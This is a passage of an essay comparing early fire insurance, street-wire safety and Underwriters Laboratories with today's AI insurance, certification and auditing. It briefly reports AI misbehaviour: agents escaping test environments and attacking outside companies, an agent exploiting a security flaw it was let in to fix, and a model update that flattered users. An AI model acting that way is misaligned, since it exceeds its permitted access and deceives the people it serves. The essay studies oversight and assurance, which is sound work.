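His defence has a weak point. Joint cancellation frightened owners because they had nowhere else to go. If new companies could easily enter and undercut the group, an owner with bad wiring could insure with one of them, and the inspectors would lose their power. The group could not be both a harmless monopoly and a fully effective enforcer. It was probably somewhere in between, since it controlled enough of the market to make cancellation a serious threat but still had to compete with outsiders. Zartman says that fear of losing the best mills to the factory mutuals pushed ordinary insurers to study fire hazards.

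The states had good reason to worry about price-fixing, but a ban on all cooperation could also weaken inspection. Insurers could inspect buildings jointly and still set their own prices, but they would have to agree not to insure buildings that failed, and that agreement itself restricts competition.

### Deaths that cost fire insurers nothing

A fire insurer's premium formula counted a lineman's death as zero loss if the building was undamaged. Fire insurers also had little power over street wires, because the company that owned the wires did not risk losing the insurance on any building by neglecting them. New York had a great many street wires in the 1880s.

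Harold Brown, an electrician who campaigned against high-voltage alternating current, listed recent victims in *Letter from Harold P Brown to New York Post*, including a boy who had touched a stray telegraph wire on East Broadway. The letter's archive dates it to June 1889, but it was probably written a year earlier. In *Dangers of Electric Lighting* (1889), Edison cited a record of nearly a hundred deaths, not all in New York. Both men had reasons to stress the danger, since Edison sold a rival direct-current system and Brown was his ally. But after a death in 1889, a coroner called the overhead wires "a constant danger to life" and urged the city to bury them, according to the report quoted in NYC Municipal Archives' *The Electric Grid*.

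The state had already passed a law in 1884 requiring large cities to have their telegraph, telephone and electric light wires underground by November 1885, as the New York Supreme Court recounts in *United States Illuminating Co. v. Grant* (1889). Compliance proved impossible, and the legislature passed further laws and set up a Board of Electrical Control. Businessmen such as Jay Gould, the head of Western Union, fought the city's orders to bury wires and won injunctions against them, according to CUNY. Without effective enforcement, the 1884 law did not prevent the deaths of 1889.

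On 9 October 1889, after several accidents, the Board told companies to stop using overhead electric light wires until its expert certified them as safe. Two days later, a Western Union lineman died in the wires above a lunchtime crowd near the Tweed Courthouse. According to an account on History News Network, Mayor Hugh Grant angrily ordered the high-voltage arc lights shut off, and much of the city went dark on 14 October. The mayor had also told the commissioner of public works to take down badly insulated wires.

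The lighting companies went to court, arguing that the Board had refused them permits for repairs and that the city should warn them before removing anything. The judges replied that the companies could have sued for the permits, and would have done so quickly if their business had depended on it. The court also held that the city could remove deadly wires at once as a public nuisance, and that the companies were responsible for inspection. Fire insurers play no part in the court's account of the dispute.

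Fire rules gave people some protection, since insulation that contains current can prevent a shock as well as a fire. But rules written mainly to protect people came much later. The Bureau of Standards, the federal government's measurement laboratory, found no generally accepted construction rules "framed from the standpoint of the life hazard", according to its *Proposed National Electrical Safety Code* (1915). The Bureau had offered to help add safety rules to the existing National Electrical Code, but most of those at a conference in November 1914 preferred to keep the rules for fire and personal safety separate. The National Electrical Safety Code therefore became a separate code, and its preliminary edition appeared more than twenty-five years after the lineman's death.

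The fire insurers' priorities had also shaped public inspection. The Bureau of Standards' *Scope and Application of the National Electrical Safety Code* (1918) explains that city electricians had a duty to protect life as well as property, but had given far more attention to fire because they had a fire code to work from. By then casualty insurers, who paid for injuries, had started using the new safety code to set premiums. They charged more where safeguards were missing and gave credits for extra protection. The charge was higher for violations that put workers in greater danger, so employers had more reason to fix those.

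## Whether insurers can do the same for AI

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched in July 2025, planning to do for AI agents much of what fire insurers did for wiring. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks, such as answering customers or changing software, with little or no human supervision. Fortune's report on the launch (2025) listed the precedents: Benjamin Franklin's mutual fire insurer, Underwriters Laboratories and the crash tests that car insurers developed.

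*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) makes the argument at length. The contributors include staff of insurers, universities, OpenAI and Anthropic, but the lead author works for AIUC, which sells the kind of insurance the paper recommends.

The case for insurers depends on who pays for a mistake. By some estimates, more than 500 firms in Britain offer to check AI systems, and a firm that passes a dangerous one risks little except its reputation. An insurer that covers a dangerous system pays the claims, so it has a reason to insist on a strict audit, and the auditor needs a standard to check against. Customers have a reason to meet that standard if doing so makes cover cheaper or is the only way to get it. Insurers can then use the claims that still come in to see where to tighten the standard. Atkinson's mill insurer took roughly this approach to its safer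 lantern.

Starting such a system is harder than running it because each part depends on the others. For example, an insurer may exclude losses caused by a fault in a supplier's model, but it cannot enforce the exclusion if the customer kept no logs for tracing the fault. Trout and colleagues expect standards to require those logs.

### What an underwriter would check

An underwriter would want to know what the agent does, which tools and data it can reach, how heavily the customer uses it and what safeguards are in place. Safeguards can matter more than the underlying technology. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted books from several companies' models. The models were similar in ability and age, but the results differed greatly, apparently because some companies had protected theirs better.

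A questionnaire is a poor way for an insurer to judge how well a firm controls its AI agents. *The Most Confident Firms Reported The Most AI Agent Incidents* (Hinton, 2026) describes a survey of 2,551 security and technology leaders that the security company RSA sponsored. Among those extremely confident that they could find every AI agent in their organisation, 49 per cent reported an incident involving an agent, against 17 per cent of the least confident. An underwriter could not tell from a form whether a firm had become confident because an incident made it invest in controls or had simply overrated itself.

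AIUC's answer is a standard called AIUC-1. According to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), it has about 50 requirements and is modeled on Moody's credit ratings and SOC 2, a common audit of how software companies protect data. The risks it covers include hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), jailbreaks (requests worded to get past a model's safeguards) and prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in material that an agent reads), according to the audit firm LRQA. Auditors examine a company's policies and controls, and testers run thousands of simulated attacks on its agents every quarter. The certificate lasts a year, according to Why You Should Join, a newsletter about start-ups.

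Atkinson also inspected every quarter. Mills changed slowly, but a developer can replace the model behind an agent overnight, so three months is a long interval for AI. AIUC also may not be independent, since it both writes the standard and sells the insurance that depends on it.

### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

Most of insurers' exposure to AI is "silent", meaning that a policy covers AI losses only because nothing in it excludes them. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent in March 2026. Insurers had charged nothing for this silent exposure, and some began to remove it.

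In 2025, W. R. Berkley introduced one of the broadest AI exclusions, for policies that cover company directors, professional mistakes and fiduciary duties. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that it applies even when a policyholder fails to notice that someone else's material came from AI. S&P Global reported that by February 2026, AIG, Great American and Berkley had asked American regulators to let them limit AI claims. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes another insurer's clause, which excludes any claim "in any way involving any actual or alleged use of generative artificial intelligence".

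The change with the widest potential reach came in January 2026, when the Insurance Services Office introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Most American general liability insurers build on the forms it drafts. The broadest exclusion, form CG 40 47, applies to bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that the form defines generative AI as any learning system trained on data that can create content or responses, including code. That definition would include almost any current chatbot or agent. In July, Joe Lam, who helped write the forms, did not know how many insurers had adopted them. He defended them by arguing that an underwriter who could not exclude AI might refuse to insure the customer at all.

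Cyber insurers, who cover losses from hacking and data theft, have mostly clarified their policies instead. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their wording in August. QBE still pays when AI contributes to a conventional cyber incident. The difficult case is when a company lets an agent into its network to repair security flaws and the agent exploits one, exposing private data. It is difficult because there is no hacker and the agent had permission to be in the network.

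Other insurers have started selling AI cover. Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL offer policies against specific failures such as hallucinations. In February 2026 the voice company ElevenLabs bought the first policy based on AIUC-1, after more than 5,000 simulated attacks on its system (Insurtech Insights, *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*). The policy covers data leaks and financial losses from hallucinations, and established insurers back it. In September CFC added AI to its intellectual property policy (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*). Cowbell followed in November with an agent policy for small firms (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). Redberry launched a British policy that prices each deployment separately, according to its assessed risk (Business Quarter, 8 December 2026,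 *Redberry launches liability insurance for AI agents*).

These policies are small. Trout and colleagues put the usual maximum payout in the tens of millions of dollars, and note that insurers exclude large outages at the companies that supply the models. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to underwriters, said in an interview that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding coverage for it (Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). She has a product to sell, but the low maximums support her view that there is a real gap in coverage.

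A blanket exclusion does much less for safety than the New York underwriters' rules did. An owner in 1881 could get cover by insulating the wires, but a company whose policy excludes all generative AI can't regain cover by adding safeguards, though bearing its own losses gives it some reason to be careful. The closest thing to the old arrangement is a separate policy with conditions. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that raised $10 million in October, plans to monitor a company's AI agents, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

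### Pricing without a loss record

The premium formula needs a probability of loss, and insurers have few AI claims from which to estimate one. Suppose an insurer has *n* policy-years without a loss, a policy-year being one policy in force for one year. If every policy has the same chance *p* of a loss each year, independently of the others, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest *p* that is still reasonably consistent with the record, at the usual 95 per cent level, is the one that makes this probability 5 per cent:

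(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 1,000 policy-years without a loss, the yearly chance of one could therefore be between near zero and 0.3 per cent. If a loss would cost $1 billion, the expected yearly loss per policy is between almost nothing and $3 million. An insurer charging $100,000 might be collecting far more than the expected loss or only a thirtieth of it. To lower the upper limit on the expected loss to $30,000, the insurer would need 100,000 policy-years without a loss.

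The mill insurers had a much easier problem because small fires were frequent. If 23 of 65 mills really did have electrical fires, the underlying rate would be between about a quarter and a half, allowing only for sampling error.

Simulated attacks can supply some of the missing data, but the same arithmetic applies to them. An agent that resisted all of 5,000 independent attacks could still fail in 600 of every million similar attacks. This estimate is useful for pricing a wrongly promised refund, but of little use for a failure that happens once in ten million attempts and costs a billion dollars, or for an attack that the testers did not think of.

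Old data also loses its value quickly. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, so it grows eightfold over a one-year policy. They also report that, in AIUC's own analysis of public data, incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 per cent between 2023 and 2025, though they call the data too noisy for strong conclusions. Meanwhile, the worst cases have become more serious. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, and by 2025 families were suing AI companies over deaths. If both trends continue, AI losses will become less like mill fires and harder to price from experience.

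Insurers have priced a rare disaster from little data before. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated the chance of a serious reactor accident at about one in 400 per reactor-year. Trout and colleagues cite a later study that found this to be the right order of magnitude. A government report from the same period had estimated one in 20,000. The insurers employed engineers and inspected plants closely, which probably helped. This is a good precedent for using engineering judgment to assess risk, but reactors keep the same basic design for decades. An engineer's assessment of a reactor therefore stays useful for much longer than an assessment of this year's AI agents.

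### One fault and thousands of claims

The rule of three assumes that losses are independent, which is doubtful for AI. Three companies supply the models for more than 80 per cent of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. If a large loss could come only from a fault in a shared model, a thousand customers using that model for a year would amount to roughly one observation, and a year without a large loss would be very weak evidence of safety.

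Correlation also changes how much money an insurer must hold. An insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $1 million loss, expects to pay $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, claims will exceed $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If every failure comes from the same fault, the insurer has a 99 per cent chance of paying nothing in a given year and a 1 per cent chance of paying $1 billion. The expected payout is the same, but in the second case the insurer needs about fifty times as much capital to cover its claims, and its customers have to pay for that.

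Small versions of this have already happened. In 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter users and encourage their delusions, and the company withdrew the update about a week later. Researchers also found a flaw that could have leaked customer data from every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce. A single court ruling could also be the common cause, by making thousands of companies liable for something nobody had thought unlawful. But many developers keep another company's model as a backup, and suppliers can often fix a flaw quickly.

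Fire insurers also faced correlated losses when a whole city burned, but they could spread their policies over many cities. An AI insurer can cover hospitals in Ohio and banks in Singapore that all depend on models from the same three suppliers. For now, Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude failures of those models from coverage. This is sensible for an insurer that wants to stay solvent, but it means no one prices the losses that could spread furthest.

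A policy limit has a similar effect. An insurer with a $50 million limit loses the same amount whether an accident costs $50 million or $50 billion, so it has no extra reason to prevent the larger one. The premium leaves out any harm above the limit, much as the fire insurer's premium left out a lineman's death. Such a policy may also give an insurer little influence over the largest developers, since Anthropic's settlement with authors over pirated books cost $1.5 billion, thirty times that limit.

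Some accidents would cost more than the whole insurance industry could pay. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes costing up to about $50 billion, and almost none beyond that. They put American losses from the attacks of 11 September 2001 at about $150 billion and from the COVID-19 pandemic at about $20 trillion.

### Whether insurers make good regulators

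Legal scholars disagree about how far insurers can replace safety regulators. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than the government, because they collect detailed information about risk and compete to use it well. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often lack the ability or the incentive. An insurer can usually protect itself more cheaply by raising its price or excluding a risk than by making its customers safer, and rivals can copy any safety research it pays for. The AI exclusions of 2025 and 2026 fit this second view well.

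The best evidence for optimism in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* comes from anaesthesia. When malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, American insurers and anaesthetists began pooling confidential claims to learn what had gone wrong. They turned the findings into recommended practices, and doctors who adopted them paid premiums 15 to 25 per cent lower. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, though better monitoring equipment, which arrived in the same years, accounts for some of that fall. The programme also relied on records of patients who had already been harmed. The nuclear operators' joint safety institute, another success that Trout and colleagues cite, followed the accident at Three Mile Island. In both cases, insurers helped an industry learn faster from accidents, but AI would need more than that if its first serious accident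 could be very large.

Cyber insurance is a closer comparison, and its record is weaker. Premiums have reached about $16 billion a year worldwide, but Trout and colleagues report that insured businesses recover only 28 per cent of their losses in an average breach. Insurers eventually agreed on some minimum controls, including a second proof of identity besides a password. They might have spread this control much earlier, but competition made them reluctant to demand it. A surge of ransomware then raised premiums sharply in 2020 and 2021. Major insurers formed a company to share their data only in 2021.

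Fire insurers solved the same problem by agreeing not to insure bad buildings. American law still lets insurers pool their claims data, but Trout and colleagues acknowledge that competition law makes it hard for them to agree on minimum requirements. They want reinsurers, who insure the insurers, to apply the pressure instead. This could work because cyber insurers pass about half their premiums to reinsurers and could not easily do without them. But reinsurers also compete with each other, and so far they have tolerated lax underwriting.

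Insurers may also prefer secrecy. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that some insurers have helped policyholders hide damaging information to avoid lawsuits. In August 2026 Claims Journal noted that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped test environments and attacked outside companies, without any reported damage. Near misses like these may never lead to a claim, so insurers would learn of them only if developers disclosed them. Trout and colleagues conclude that governments will have to require some disclosure.

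### Compulsory cover and government backstops

A developer that dislikes an insurer's conditions can go without insurance. An earlier paper by Cristian Trout, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), proposes removing that option for developers of frontier models. They would be liable for catastrophes up to a limit, even if they had not been negligent, and would have to insure that liability. An insurer would then have to examine every such developer.

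The pricing problem is a serious objection to mandatory insurance, because a legal requirement to buy a policy does not help insurers who cannot tell whether it should cost almost nothing or $3 million. Cautious insurers might refuse everyone, which would amount to a ban that no legislature had voted for, and eager ones might cover anyone who paid. The required amount of coverage is also hard to choose, since a low amount would leave most of the cost of a catastrophe out of the premium and a high one might exceed what any insurer is willing to sell. The proposal is stronger if insurers can judge AI risks through engineering assessments, as nuclear insurers did, and Trout relies on that precedent.

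*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cap on liability as a reward for AI developers that earn certification from a federal body. The cap is modeled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what the American nuclear industry must pay for an accident to the maximum insurance available to it. Kierans and colleagues concede that a cap does not reduce the harm itself. Victims or taxpayers would bear any losses above the cap, and the developer would have less to lose from a very large accident. Certification would have to make up for the lost deterrent, so a weak standard could leave the public worse off than ordinary liability would.

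For the largest losses, Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual insurer owned by the frontier developers, with the government paying above a certain level. A mutual would give each developer a financial reason to watch the others, as Atkinson's mill owners had. But it would have few members, and one catastrophe could ruin it. A government guarantee would solve that problem, but it would weaken the members' reason to be careful unless the government charged for it or set safety conditions. The government could set such conditions more easily before a disaster. After September 2001, insurers abruptly withdrew terrorism cover, which halted construction projects and grounded airlines until governments stepped in. A government rescuing an industry in that position has little time to negotiate over safety.

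## How Underwriters Laboratories tested and labelled products

An inspector could see whether an electrician had run a wire properly, but not whether its rubber insulation was any good. Brearley explains that testing the rubber took a laboratory, special training and more time than an inspector had. UL did this testing for the fire insurers, and by the 1920s wholesalers, builders and city inspectors also relied on its judgment.

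Merrill opened UL with one helper and a clerk, and in 1895 they ran 75 tests on a budget of $3,000, or $40 a test, according to Underwriters Laboratories. The company profile *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc* reports 1,000 tests in the first five years. The work soon spread beyond electricity to acetylene, a new lighting gas. Early acetylene generators tended to explode and cause fires, so the insurers assigned an engineer to study them.

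UL published its first safety standard, for tin-clad fire doors, in 1903 (Brady 2023, *129 Years*). In the nine years before that, it must have relied on rules that others had written and on its engineers' judgment. In 1923 it still kept some of its requirements for new products as typed documents, filing five copies of each, and Brearley joked that another volume existed only "in the brains of the test engineers". UL could therefore test a product before anyone had written a standard for it, but the manufacturer of a new device could not look up what it had to do to pass.

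### One switch, from application to retest

In about 1916, a manufacturer with a new switch for household lamps might have had customers asking whether UL had approved it. To have the switch tested, the manufacturer applied to UL and sent a description. UL replied with the number and sizes of samples it wanted, and it often asked for many samples of a small device. The process could take from ten days to six months, and averaged one month in 1916.

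The engineers checked whether the switch suited its purpose, whether it was strong and well insulated, and whether it could overheat. They also checked for arcing, in which current jumps a gap and gives off intense heat. To test durability, they had a machine turn the switch on and off 6,000 times with current flowing through it. This took less than half a day and matched about sixteen years of nightly use. The switch then had to work as well as before, or at least remain serviceable.

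About half of the products that manufacturers submitted passed. But a manufacturer could correct a fault and try again, so the share that eventually passed was probably higher. *Fire Protection History-Part 69* (Schulte, 2011) reproduces a 1909 committee report with figures for metal window frames that held fire-resistant glass. By then, 210 types had been approved, minor defects had kept six from approval, and ten had either failed outright or been withdrawn by their makers.

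If the switch passed, the engineers recommended it to a council of experts from insurance organisations and government. UL had one council of 22 members in 1914. By 1922 it had five, and the electrical council alone had 48 members. Each member received the full test report and voted by post. UL then sent the result to its branches and to the insurance organisations that subscribed to its bulletin, and added the switch to a list of approved electrical appliances that it reissued twice a year.

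Before the manufacturer received any labels, an engineer visited the factory to see whether it could make the switch in quantity. UL wrote a handbook of checks for that factory and gave the manufacturer a copy, so that the local inspector could not make up his own requirements. The inspector examined the first batch before he handed over any labels. After that he visited regularly, sometimes without notice. The manufacturer could not change the design, even to improve it, without consulting UL.

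UL also retested goods from shops and from buildings where people had used them for some time. Some products, such as fire pumps and acetylene generators, did not carry labels, and UL re-examined those at least once a year.

Merrill considered these later checks essential. In a 1914 speech that Schulte (2012) reprints in *Fire Protection History-Part 91*, he called it a "fallacy" to judge a factory's whole output by tests on a sample. By then 60 per cent of UL's work took place outside its laboratories, and its inspectors covered about 1,000 factories.

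The label service grew quickly after it began in 1906:

| Period | Labels |
|---|---|
| Year to March 1909 | 14.4 million |
| 1912 | about 30 million |
| 1913 | about 40 million |
| 1915 | 50 million |
| 1922 | 50 million a month |

Brearley dates the last figure to 1922, while UL's authorised history dates it to 1923. Either way, the yearly total rose about twelvefold after 1915. These figures measure how widely the label was used but not how many fires it prevented.

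### Causing the failure first

UL's engineers tried to break products before the public used them. "We give it hell," one of them said. Brearley calls the method the "worst treatment" test. If a device had a motor, they jammed the motor and left the current on to see whether anything nearby caught fire. If a device heated water from a tap, they cut off the water.

Underwriters Laboratories had not tested an electric hand dryer for washrooms before, so it had no earlier results for comparison. Its testers tied down the foot switch, as if someone had left a bucket on it, and found that the dryer would not set fire to nearby materials. They also put small objects into the nozzle, as boys might do with marbles. The manufacturer changed the design as a result.

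When UL tested a coin-operated petrol pump, its engineers considered what would happen if the pump took a motorist's money and gave him no petrol. He might attack it with a rock, which could cause a leak and then a fire. They therefore checked that the coin slots closed whenever the tank was empty or the pump had lost the air pressure it needed. Brearley says UL had never met a problem like this. Although the product was a petrol pump, this is about as clear an example of engineers anticipating an accident as the electrical record offers.

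Insurers who learned from fires had to wait for one to happen, and the fire often destroyed the evidence. In a laboratory, engineers could start a fire themselves with little damage, watch it, ask for a change to the product and test again. This method suited electrical goods because heat, wear and current affect a switch in much the same way on a workbench as in a kitchen. One sample could also represent thousands of others if the factory made them all alike.

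The engineers' report on a ten-cent electric toaster shows what they could learn in half an hour. The toaster was a metal frame with exposed heating elements and drew 580 watts. They placed it on a bare pine board, and within six minutes flames surrounded it. After 25 minutes of tests, the heat had destroyed the insulation on the ends of the supply wires, so both bare wires could touch the frame.

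UL examined electrical products only when manufacturers asked it to, so a manufacturer could sell a product first and submit it later, or never. Testing came before accidents only if the manufacturer had a reason to submit the product in time. Insurers and city inspectors gave makers of wiring and switches that reason, because they looked for UL's label when they inspected a building. They had much less influence over a toaster that a householder bought and plugged in after the inspection.

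Deliberate failures also helped persuade people. Soon after the laboratory opened, Merrill invited Chicago's fire insurers, some of whom were funding it, to a demonstration. His staff showed how current could burn holes in a metal pipe and how quickly a light bulb could set a paper lampshade on fire, a danger the insurers could see without waiting for a claim. They also displayed an object from a real fire, a carved wooden head that had caused one at the Grand Pacific Hotel.

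Most of UL's tests applied lessons from past accidents to new products. Its engineers checked the hand dryer for overheating, for example, because overheated appliances had already caused many fires. This protected the people who would use the dryer but did not reveal a new kind of danger. UL was much better at finding known faults in new products than at finding faults nobody had seen before. Brearley admits that new hazards often went unrecognised until there were "mysterious fires" or unexplained explosions, as had happened with acetylene.

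According to UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago’s Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire*, the 1903 fire helped inspire the UL label, apparently because Merrill saw how easily companies could sell worthless fire protection products. He wanted to help buyers recognise products that worked.

### Who paid for the tests

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the insurers who first funded UL wanted to protect cities and their own profits. This arrangement was good for honest testing, because the organisations funding the tests represented companies that would have to pay for fire damage. The insurers eventually contributed a quarter of a million dollars, according to Merrill.

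UL's financial separation from the National Board in 1917 was more gradual than UL's own history suggests. Schulte's *Fire Protection History-Part 49* (2011) reprints a 1912 speech by the National Board's president, George Babb, who said the Board had paid for UL's buildings and equipment but that manufacturers were already paying the running costs of their tests.

The insurers had legal reasons to want some distance from UL. In December 1911 a fire hose manufacturer sued the National Board, alleging that the Board was a monopoly that had damaged the manufacturer's business. A Board official later wrote to Merrill about the need to keep the Board out of such disputes. Merrill also wanted UL to be independent of what some outsiders saw as the insurers' agenda.

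UL depended on fees from manufacturers, which gave it a reason to please them. It partly addressed this by charging them whether their products passed or failed, so it earned nothing extra from the test itself by approving a bad switch.

However, a switch brought in years of fees for factory inspections and labels only if it passed. This follow-up work was already more than half of UL's activity in 1914, so UL had a substantial incentive to pass products. It had little scope to profit from doing so, because it ran as a service and charged roughly what the work cost. But it still had salaries to pay, and if it had become known for rejecting everyone, it would have had little to inspect.

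Insurers also kept some influence over UL after 1917. Alphonso Dugan, a manager at the Hartford Fire Insurance Company, chaired its board from 1921 to 1938. Manufacturers paid for the tests, but insurers, who would lose money from bad tests, still oversaw the laboratory. This oversight was probably a stronger safeguard than the rule on fees.

### What kept the label honest

Much of the evidence about how UL tested and labelled products comes from UL itself. UL held the copyright to Brearley's book, and UL's authorised history praises the label's "incorruptible credibility". The authorised history also reprints passages from Scott Knowles's *The Disaster Experts*, an outside historian's study of how insurance inspectors, engineers and other specialists gained influence over public safety. According to UL, Knowles considers Merrill's councils significant in the history of risk prevention. But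 UL chose which passages to reprint, so they are not an independent assessment of its work.

The councils were only partly independent of UL. UL excluded officials with a personal interest in a decision, but not its own staff. Brearley lists Merrill as a member of three of the five councils. Most council members could give the engineers' work an outside review, but three of the seven people on the burglary council worked for UL, so in that field UL was largely reviewing its own work. On the fire council, only two of the 28 members worked for UL.

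UL's engineers also advised the manufacturers whose products they judged. The authorised history says UL took pride in not acting as a consultant on failed products, but Brearley credits the engineers' early criticism with helping hundreds of products succeed. In one case he describes, a device passed after four engineers had suggested changes, and the manufacturer gave each of them a thousand-dollar watch. They handed the watches to Merrill, who returned them to the manufacturer after a stormy meeting. Even without gifts, an engineer who has suggested a change may find it hard to judge the result impartially.

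Competitors were a more reliable check. The 1909 committee report notes that manufacturers scrutinised the quality of their rivals' labelled goods. They knew the products well and gained if UL caught a rival lowering its quality. The same report puts the average cost of inspections and labels at less than 0.5 per cent of the cost of the goods, so an honest manufacturer had little to gain by leaving the scheme.

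For some industries, UL also gave factories demerits for failed tests, with more for the important ones. In one roofing test, a failure rate of 5 per cent earned 30 demerits, or six per percentage point. A rate of 7 per cent earned 48 rather than 42, because it was above a "critical point" of 6 per cent. A factory with too many demerits was ordered, usually by telegram, to stop using the label while UL investigated. UL also regularly sent manufacturers a table of everyone's scores, listed by code letter. Each manufacturer knew only its own letter, but could see whether it was falling behind the others before it lost the label.

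In 1923 UL did not publicize products that failed and sent the reasons only to the manufacturer. It had been somewhat more open in 1909, when members of the National Fire Protection Association could pay $15 a year for cards that included criticisms of unapproved devices. Keeping failures private probably made manufacturers more willing to submit unproven designs. It also meant that a shopper who saw a toaster without a label could not find out whether it had failed a test or had never been tested.

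### What the tests missed

Asbestos also saved many lives, according to the authorised history, but UL's fire tests did not cover its danger to the lungs. UL's engineers do not seem to have suspected it. When they tested the ten-cent toaster, they used a square of asbestos in place of the bread.

UL could test for poisons when it had thought of the danger. In 1920 it published a study of carbon tetrachloride, a liquid used in some fire extinguishers, for which its chemists collected and analysed the gases that formed when the liquid came into contact with fire. The dangers of asbestos would have been much harder to detect, even for someone who suspected them, because the diseases it causes usually take decades to appear. UL could use a machine to reproduce sixteen years of switching in half a day, but it had no way to speed up the effects of asbestos on a worker's lungs.

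A test could also cover the right hazard and still give the wrong result. UL's engineers needed observations from real fires to discover that their furnace test of building materials was too easy. By 1909 they had noticed that materials behaved differently in real fires than in the furnace. They suspected that a small sample could expand freely as it heated, whereas material in a building would be held in place by the surrounding structure and damaged. They began looking for ways to restrain the samples.

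Factories could depart from an approved design without their owners knowing. One manufacturer with twelve plants in the label service thought UL's visits were unnecessary because his own specifications were stricter than UL's. UL's inspectors found that some plants were not using his test methods and that none of his own inspectors were rejecting defective goods. It took three years to correct all the problems. Brearley rightly presents this as a success for the label service, but a laboratory that had tested only the samples would have kept vouching for the product.

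Some sellers lied about whether their products were approved. At an auction in Brooklyn in early 1922, dealers asked whether a case of electrical receptacles had approval. The auctioneer said it had, and the bidding reached ten dollars a hundred. The buyer found that the receptacles were not on UL's list and complained loudly. When the auctioneer put them up again, the best offer was four dollars. He tried the same thing with a batch of fuses and had to call off that sale too. The dealers knew about the list and could check it, but a householder who bought the same receptacles in a shop would probably have had to take the seller's word.

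## How AI systems are tested and certified

Successors to the laboratory that Merrill founded still issue labels, some of them now for AI products. In October 2025 UL Solutions, which carries on UL's commercial testing, issued UL 3115, a set of safety requirements for products that contain AI. Other assessors test frontier models, audit the companies that build them or certify how a company manages its AI. A developer can call any of these assessments independent assurance, but a customer learns very different things from each.

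### What assessors examine and what a pass means

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as whether it can write code that exploits a security flaw. A safeguard evaluation measures how well the developer's protections stop people from misusing that ability. Testers can run a benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks, or try to defeat the protections, which is known as red-teaming. Government institutes and specialist organisations, such as the research non-profit METR, do some of this work.

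*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the field as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only "black-box" access, meaning that they could send a model requests and read its answers but could not look inside it. It also found that few could test a model before its public release. A good result therefore means that these testers found no dangerous ability, or no way past the safeguards, in the time they had. More skilled testers might have found one. Benchmark scores can also mislead, for example if the model's training data included the test questions.

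An auditor of a company's practices checks whether the developer does what it says it does and whether that meets some standard. The auditor needs internal documents, interviews with staff and access to models. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because a developer runs many models at once, and a test of the public chatbot would miss an internal research model with wider permissions. It would also miss poor security around the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, which a thief could use to run the model without any safeguards. A pass means that the company followed its policies and the relevant standards in the areas the auditor examined. Brundage and colleagues think this kind of auditing did not yet fully exist at the end of 2025, though they count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models among the first limited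 examples.

Management-system certificates have the narrower purpose of assessing how an organisation governs its AI. UL Solutions' *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services* describes ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that sets requirements for the policies, roles and processes involved. Certification firms check these mainly through documents and interviews. A pass means that the organisation has a system for managing AI, but gives little information about any particular model. A company could follow every procedure and still release something dangerous if its procedures led it to accept the risk.

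UL 3115 applies to products such as robot vacuum cleaners, alongside the safety standards that already cover them. Assessors from UL Solutions review evidence on how the manufacturer designed the AI, how robust it is, what data it uses and how people oversee it. A pass means that the product has appropriate safety measures for its intended use and level of risk, but the manufacturer remains responsible for how it works. UL calls the document an "outline of investigation", its term for requirements that have not yet gone through the consensus process for a full standard. Before 1903, UL similarly tested products for which it had published no standard.

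UL Solutions sells training and advice on AI safety as well as certification, which revives an old conflict of interest. In the 1920s, UL engineers had trouble judging products they had helped to improve. The reliance on intended use is a bigger limitation for frontier models. A vacuum cleaner has an obvious intended use, but people use the same general-purpose model to write poems, diagnose rashes and run payroll software.

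### Four levels of assurance

Two audits of the same company can deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much trust an audit deserves. At each higher level, the auditor checks more directly and relies less on what the company says.

| Level | Duration | Main evidence | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
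|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box tests of several versions of a model, some with filters off; its written reasoning; the company's own statements | Abilities that take skill to draw out; practice that differs from the documents; any concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
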